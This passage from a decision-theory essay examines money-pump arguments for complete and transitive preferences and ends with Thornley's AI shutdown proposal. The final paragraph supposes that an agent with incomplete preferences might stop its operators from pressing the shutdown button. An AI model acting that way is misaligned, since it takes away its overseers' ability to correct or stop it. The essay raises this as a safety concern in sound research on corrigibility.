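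If A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A, Unidimensional Continuity gives an option A⁻ such that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. Since C ~ A ≻ A⁻, the agent prefers C to A⁻, which completes the cycle B ≻ C ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.

For A ≻ B ~ C ~ A, the same steps give C ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. By Unidimensional Continuity, there is then a C⁻ such that C ≻ C⁻ ≻ A⁻. Since B ~ C ≻ C⁻, the agent prefers B to C⁻. The agent therefore has the cyclic preferences B ≻ C⁻ ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.

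The coffee drinker who can't taste the difference made by a single lump of sugar shows how this works, if the drinker also cares about small amounts of money. The drinker prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for free, because the extra sweetness is worth two cents. But the drinker prefers two lumps for one cent to three for two cents, because they taste the same and cost less. For the same reason, the drinker prefers one lump for free to two for one cent.

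Unidimensional IP-Transitivity is a special case of transitivity, so the approach partly assumes what it is meant to prove. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and between the free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston for $1, but who prefers the free trip to Boston to the $1 trip. Anyone who finds these preferences reasonable will reject the principle.

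Gustafsson answers that indifference which ignores small costs has the same weakness as a gap. If small charges for Austin don't break the traveller's indifference, the Precaution Money Pump applies with indifference in place of the gaps, and the traveller pays $1 for an Austin trip that was free. If small charges do break the indifference, the souring approach produces a cycle, so the defender of transitivity has a reply in both cases. But this reply assumes that the indifference persists whichever option carries the small cost. The threshold agent's does not, so neither argument applies to that agent.

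### Three events and three gambles

The *eventwise approach*, which Gustafsson first published in 2010, avoids Unidimensional IP-Transitivity. It uses three events, each with positive probability, exactly one of which must happen. The coffee drinker's gambles are as follows.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| G₂ | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
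| G₃ | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

The Strong Principle of Eventwise Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if its outcome is at least as preferred in every event and strictly preferred in at least one. The drinker must therefore prefer G₁ to G₂, because three lumps are better than one in event 1 and the drinker is indifferent between the two gambles' outcomes in the other events. By the same reasoning, the drinker must prefer G₂ to G₃ because of event 3, and G₃ to G₁ because of event 2. These preferences form a strict cycle, G₁ ≻ G₂ ≻ G₃ ≻ G₁.

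If the threshold agent's missing preferences are indifference, the pump in this table works against it too, with 10 in place of three lumps, 9.4 in place of two and 8.8 in place of one. The exploiter can charge a fee of 1.1 for G₁, due only with a small probability within event 1. By dominance, the agent prefers G₁ without the fee to G₁ with it, but still prefers G₁ with the fee to G₂. If the missing preferences are gaps, dominance does not apply, because it requires a weak preference in every event.

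Gustafsson argues that the standard counterexamples to transitivity are not counterexamples to dominance, so this argument doesn't assume the point at issue. But dominance may assume part of Independence, another axiom the book later defends. Gustafsson grants that the souring approach is better in this respect, but also defends dominance against its best-known counterexamples without using transitivity.

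In *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin raises a different objection, about scope rather than circularity. He accepts the dominance principle for the sake of argument but doubts that the required gambles are always available. One reason is that the probabilities that matter are the agent's own. An exploiter may set up a roulette wheel with three equal areas, but if the agent thinks one area can't come up, it has no strict preference that depends on that area, and the cycle breaks.

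Mongin's more serious worry is that preferences may depend on events. A climber doesn't know how fit they will be in a year. They would find Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso equally dull if they were in excellent shape, and equally horrendous if they were in mediocre shape. In fair shape, they would prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either. If the three events are the three levels of fitness, the table contains only one strict preference, and there is no cycle. Mongin adds that using coloured areas on a wheel instead doesn't help, because the colour doesn't determine how fit the climber will be, and so what they will prefer.

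A reply can be built from *Money-Pump Arguments*. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as including everything the agent cares about, so climbing Mont Blanc when fit and climbing it when unfit are different outcomes. Before learning how fit they will be, the climber chooses between uncertain prospects, and Gustafsson's dominance principle allows a gamble to yield such a prospect in an event. If the climber now has the original preferences over these prospects, those preferences should stay the same whatever colour comes up on a wheel unrelated to fitness.

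Even if an agent distrusts the wheel, the argument requires only a possible situation with three events that the agent takes seriously. Mongin's objection therefore limits which partitions an exploiter can use, but the preferences themselves still seem exploitable.

### Gap or indifference?

In the career example, the strict preferences alone show that negative transitivity fails, but concluding that there is a gap requires a further assumption. In the small-improvement argument, that assumption is transitivity. Suppose the agent prefers neither A nor B to the other, and prefers A⁺, a slightly improved version of A, to A but not to B. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require it to prefer A⁺ to B. The agent doesn't, so there must be a gap between A and B.

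Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, points out that one can reverse the argument by assuming Completeness instead. The agent must then be indifferent between A and B, so transitivity fails. The pattern of preferences alone doesn't favour either conclusion. Raleigh also cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that a clear majority of people violate transitivity in such cases.

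An exact account of the assumptions comes from van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*. They distinguish three changes to an option X that has no strict preference to Y in either direction, and ask what would establish a gap between X and Y:

- For an improvement, the required assumption is that if X⁺ ≻ X and X ~ Y, then X⁺ ≻ Y.
- For a deterioration, as in the career example, it is that if Y ~ X and X ≻ X⁻, then Y ≻ X⁻.
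- For a neutral change, it is that indifference is transitive.

In each case, the inference is valid exactly when the three options satisfy the assumption. In the career example, transitivity of indifference alone would show that there is a gap between the clarinet and at least one of the law careers, but not which one.

Van Hees and colleagues also find that showing there is a gap somewhere among the three options requires Suzumura consistency, which Gustafsson calls Strong Acyclicity. It requires that if a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y, the agent doesn't prefer Y to X. Without this condition, the same pattern of strict preferences can come from a ranking that is complete and acyclic.

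The Precaution Money Pump doesn't need any of these assumptions, because it works whether the missing preferences are gaps or indifference. Earlier pumps for transitivity did depend on the difference. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) notes that the preferences in the career example could be described as incomplete or as indeterminate. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate. The 2022 book avoids this problem by arguing for Completeness first.

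In the same book, Gustafsson withdraws a claim from the earlier paper because the claim violates Future-Choice Independence. The 2016 claim was that giving up A in the Single-Souring Money Pump is irrational if the agent later chooses A⁻, but would have been permissible if the agent had later chosen B.

Van Hees and colleagues conclude that small-amendment cases may raise a problem for rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete, on the grounds that Suzumura consistency rules out money pumps. Gustafsson rejects a similar claim by Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, because incomplete preferences can satisfy this condition and still be exploitable. The agent with two scales, for example, has fully transitive preferences and still pays, provided the precaution principle holds. But van Hees and colleagues' conclusion does fit the threshold agent. If this agent is indifferent wherever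 it lacks a preference, the three gambles produce a cycle, but if it has preferential gaps there and ignores small losses in every form, an exploiter can't use any of these arguments against it.

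## Whether coherent agents need complete preferences

The agent with two scales loses money in the Precaution Money Pump only because it might take B⁻ at the last node. By then it has refused B, which it prefers to B⁻. If it rejected B⁻ for that reason, it would keep A, and it would no longer have a precautionary reason to take B at node 3. An agent can therefore try to avoid paying, while keeping its preferential gaps, by letting its past choices constrain later ones.

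### Never settling for less than a refused option

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *The Shutdown Problem* for giving AI systems incomplete preferences. He proposes a policy under which an agent that has turned down an option X never chooses anything it strictly disprefers to X. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the agent may swap A for B, but it then refuses A⁻.

| Node | Offer | Refused so far | What the policy leaves open |
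|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | nothing | take A⁻ or go on |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | A⁻ | go on |
| 3 | B | A⁻, A⁻⁻ | take B or go on |
| 4 | B⁻ | A⁻, A⁻⁻, B | keep A |

An agent that gets past node 1 ends up with A or B and pays nothing. The policy doesn't restrict its choice at node 1, because the agent hasn't refused anything yet. If the agent looks ahead, it sees that continuing leads to A or B. It prefers A to A⁻ and doesn't prefer A⁻ to B, so continuing could be better than paying and can't be worse.

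Thornley holds that the policy protects against every money pump for Completeness, but as worded it fails in one case. If the agent is sure that it would take B at node 3, its choice at node 1 is effectively between A⁻ and B. These are in a gap, so it might pay the fee and end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A, all without breaking the policy. To prevent this, the agent has to compare whole plans at the start and discard any plan whose outcome is worse than another's. Paying at node 1 leads to a worse outcome than refusing every offer, so the agent would discard the plan to pay.

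The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent passes up X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because X ≻ Y. Ruling out Y would conflict with the agent's preferences only if Y ≻ Z. But then X ≻ Z by transitivity, so both remaining options are worse than X, and an agent with foresight would have taken X.

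With cyclic preferences, by contrast, the policy can require an agent to override a preference. In the upfront version of the dean's pump, it forbids a candidate who has refused the associate post from taking the assistant post, which is worse. The candidate must therefore keep the full professorship, despite preferring the assistant post. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that even the argument against cycles seems to assume agents with no memory. Under Decision-Tree Separability, an agent can remember the options it refused, but they make no difference to what is rational now. Still, the objection has more force against the pump for gaps, because there an agent can use its memory without overriding a preference.

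### Keeping to a plan

Rabinowicz's Conservative Approach gives a similar result by requiring an agent that has adopted a plan to follow it unless it prefers not to. If the two-scale agent plans to end up with A, it refuses the first two offers. It also refuses B at node 3 and B⁻ at node 4, because it doesn't prefer either to A. Thornley's policy would have let it take B at node 3.

Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative Approach would block the argument for Completeness if rationality required agents to follow it, but he denies that rationality requires this. At node 4, the agent has no preference between A and B⁻. When it made its plan, it presumably rejected the plan ending in B⁻ only because another plan ended in B. That other plan is no longer available, so the reason no longer applies. Taking B⁻ would make the earlier refusal of B look irrational, but that refusal is in the past,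 and B is a sunk cost.

One could try to give the agent a reason by including its history in the outcomes. "B⁻ after refusing B" would then be a different outcome from plain B⁻, and the agent could prefer A to it. Gustafsson discusses a case from the economist Mark Machina in which history seems to matter. A mother can give a treat to Abigail or to Benjamin. She is indifferent between the two but prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child herself. Once the coin has favoured Abigail, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat, even though Benjamin could still have it.

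Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, so a treat given fairly and a treat given unfairly are different outcomes. He argues that a preference for not having been money-pumped is harder to defend, because the free option is already gone at the moment of choice. His argument restricts what agents may rationally care about, not just how their preferences are structured. Thornley's policy doesn't violate this restriction, because the agent still has a gap between A and B⁻ and uses its history only to decide between options it can't rank.

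### A policy that rationality does not require

Gustafsson's reply shows at most that taking B⁻ at node 4 would not be irrational. An agent can follow a policy even if breaking it would not be irrational. Someone with no preference about where to sit on a train might always take a window seat, and anyone who knows this can predict where they will sit.

Even so, the precaution principle requires the agent to take B at node 3, because its derivation does not depend on what the agent expects to do. A defender of the policy therefore has to reject a premise, and the best candidate is the Irrationality of Single Sourings. The defender can keep the Principle of Unexploitability, because refusing every offer in this pump yields A, and B⁻ is not a souring of A.

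The defender could limit the Irrationality of Single Sourings to agents that had no good reason to expect to avoid the soured option. An agent that had good reason and took B⁻ anyway would only have made a mistaken prediction, as in Rabinowicz's repaired example. The precaution principle would then not apply at node 3 to an agent that reliably follows the policy, and the pump would fail.

An agent's grounds for being sure it will keep A depend on what kind of agent it is. A person who deliberates again at node 4 and finds nothing wrong with B⁻ may have little basis for being sure. A machine that follows the policy because of how it was built has a better basis, whether or not the policy gives it a reason at that moment. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for Completeness, because the argument works only if a rational agent must guard against a future choice even when it has excellent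 evidence that it will not make it.

Expected scores give such an agent no reason for caution either. It is certain to keep A at node 4, so continuing from node 3 is worth exactly as much to it as A, and it has a preferential gap between A and B.

Some of the principle's appeal may come from cases of indifference. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, it could treat a gamble between A and B⁻ like a gamble between B and B⁻, which is clearly worse than B for certain. It can't make that substitution if it has a preferential gap between A and B. Someone who can't compare an apple with a banana has no obvious reason to prefer the banana to a gamble that will almost certainly give them the apple but has a tiny chance of giving them a slightly worse banana.

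In this pump, an agent that cares only about the first scale refuses every offer and keeps A, which scores 10 on that scale. An agent that cares only about the second scale goes on to node 3 and takes B, which scores 10 on that one. Neither pays, so an agent that picks one scale at the start and sticks to it doesn't pay either.

One can also count preferential gaps as indifference and doubt that any money pump can exploit the resulting failures of transitivity. The Precaution Money Pump can, but only if the precaution principle holds.

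### A rule that provably avoids losses

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea of comparing whole plans into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. It has two parts:

- The agent considers only plans that are acceptable now. It eliminates any plan that it strictly disprefers to another available plan, and then any plan that it regards as indifferent to an eliminated one.
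- Among the plans that remain, it picks one that was not strictly worse, at an earlier point, than another such plan.

At node 1 of the Precaution Money Pump, the plans lead to A, A⁻, A⁻⁻, B and B⁻. The rule eliminates the three soured options and leaves A and B, which fixes the gap in Thornley's policy. If the agent reaches node 4, its present preferences permit both A and B⁻, but it keeps A because the plan leading to B⁻ was worse at node 1 than the plan leading to B.

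Petersen proves that the rule prevents sure losses and missed sure gains for any agent whose preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency, which means that if a chain of weak preferences ranks A at least as high as B, the agent doesn't strictly prefer B to A. The proofs cover both agents that choose the plan that looks best afresh at each node and agents that use backward induction. Under uncertainty, only the result for the first kind requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Backward induction without the historical part of the rule doesn't always prevent these losses and missed gains, even when the agent works through each possible way of breaking a tie and picks the best result.

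Petersen also proves that Suzumura-consistent agents are immune to forcing money pumps under certainty, even if they don't look ahead. This is compatible with Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, which Gustafsson calls forcing and which works on fully transitive preferences, because the two use different definitions of "forcing". Petersen calls a pump forcing when the agent's preferences compel it to take a loss, whereas Gustafsson calls a pump forcing when rationality requires the agent to go along. In the Precaution Money Pump, that requirement comes from the precaution principle, not from the preferences alone.

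The theorems therefore show that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and never lose because of them, but not that an agent is irrational if it ignores the rule at node 4. Gustafsson's argument requires only that such an agent isn't irrational. Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

### Acting as if preferences were complete

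Another objection is that these policies work, but they make the agent behave as if its preferences had no gaps. Once the agent has given up A for B, it will always choose B over A⁻, just as if it preferred B.

Thornley answers that this happens only gradually. The agent acts as if its preferences were complete once, for every pair of options in a gap, it has turned down something better than one of the two. In the two-scale example, six pairs are in gaps. Turning down A settles the four that contain A⁻ or A⁻⁻, but not the two that contain A.

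An observer could also detect the remaining gaps in the agent's preferences if offers come without warning. Suppose the agent chooses A over B, then swaps A for B, and then declines to swap B for A⁺, a slightly improved A. If its preferences were complete, the first two choices would show that it was indifferent between A and B, so it would have to prefer A⁺ to B and accept the last swap. Thornley's policy allows it to decline. The test assumes that the agent prefers A⁺ to A, because an observer who may ascribe any preferences to the agent can make any behaviour fit a complete ranking.

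The objection is stronger if the agent can plan ahead. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers the agent will receive. If it lands heads, the agent can gain 6 points on the first scale and lose 1 on the second. If it lands tails, the scales are reversed. Whichever offer comes, the agent has no preference between accepting and refusing it. But planning to accept either offer has an expected gain of 2.5 points on each scale, while planning to refuse both has an expected gain of zero. An agent that compares plans by their expected scores must therefore not plan to refuse both.

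The agent may still plan to accept only the heads offer, with an expected gain of 3 on the first scale and an expected loss of 0.5 on the second. An agent that gave the first scale more than six times the weight of the second would do the same. Now suppose the agent knows it will face the coin toss twice. If it accepts only the heads offer the first time and only the tails offer the second time, it expects to gain 2.5 on each scale, but it could have expected to gain 5 on each by accepting every offer. To avoid such losses, it has to trade off the two scales consistently across both tosses.

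More generally, if an agent of this kind can randomise between finitely many plans, every plan that isn't worse than another on both scales maximises some weighted sum of the expected scores. So in any single problem that it fully foresees, the agent chooses a plan that some agent with complete preferences could also have chosen. Its preferences remain incomplete in that they don't determine which weights it will act on.

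Petersen argues that this does not make the agent's preferences complete. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. After its first steps we can predict where it will end up, but it could acceptably have gone the other way. A commenter on the post objects that the rule merely moves the completion to the start, because from then on the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, since the mule's preferences are incomplete but, if it goes to the hay, it takes the same route as a mule that prefers hay.

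Petersen proves that if new choices arise among options the agent already knew about, its choice between the acceptable ones remains arbitrary. If options it didn't foresee appear, its past can settle some choices between options in a gap, but only up to a limit. Assuming that preference and comparability are both transitive, the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare options within a class but not across classes. At least as many options as there are classes stay open to arbitrary choice. In the two-scale example, the versions of A form one class and the versions of B another, and the agent can always choose either A or B when both are on offer.

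### Rational agents and artificial agents

Thornley distinguishes the claim that rationality requires complete preferences from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have them. Gustafsson argues only for the first claim. Writers on AI risk have often relied on the second, citing "coherence theorems" that supposedly show that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility.

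John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is the best-known one cited to show that coherent agents need complete preferences. It states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including Completeness, but it is not about losses. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating the axioms can lead to losses, but they need further premises. Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all rely on Completeness, so an objection to his argument for Completeness also affects them, although one can defend the transitivity of strict preference separately.

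Getting from the first claim to the second requires showing that advanced agents won't follow a policy like Thornley's. They have good reason to follow one, since it makes them no worse off by their own preferences and protects them from losses. What a system trained to follow the policy will do depends little on whether a philosopher would call departing from it irrational. The coin-toss example is better evidence for the second claim, because the pressure it shows towards consistent trade-offs doesn't depend on the precaution principle.

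Whether complete preferences are feasible doesn't settle whether coherent agents need them. No agent could store a ranking of every pair of options, but Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options when comparing them. A calculator can similarly work out a sum without having stored it. *The Shutdown Problem* instead defines an agent as preferring X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y. On that definition, an agent's preferences can depend on its earlier choices. An agent that has given up A reliably chooses B over A⁻, but might choose either if it faced the same pair with no earlier choices.

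Thornley's proposal for AI shutdown depends on gaps of this kind. It aims for an agent that pursues its goals competently but neither prevents nor causes its shutdown button being pressed. The agent should prefer doing its task well to doing it badly over the same period, but have no preference between a long run and an early shutdown, even if the long run goes slightly worse. These preferences are the two-gap violation of negative transitivity, with A as a good long run, A⁻ as a slightly worse one and B as an early shutdown.

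If the agent had to complete its preferences, it would generally prefer either that the button be pressed or that it not be pressed, and so have a reason to bring that about. The comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raises the same worry about an agent whose preferences stay incomplete. If the agent arbitrarily picks a plan in which nobody presses the button, it might carry out that plan by stopping its operators from pressing it. Petersen's theorems don't rule this out, because they restrict which outcomes the agent may accept but not how it brings them about.
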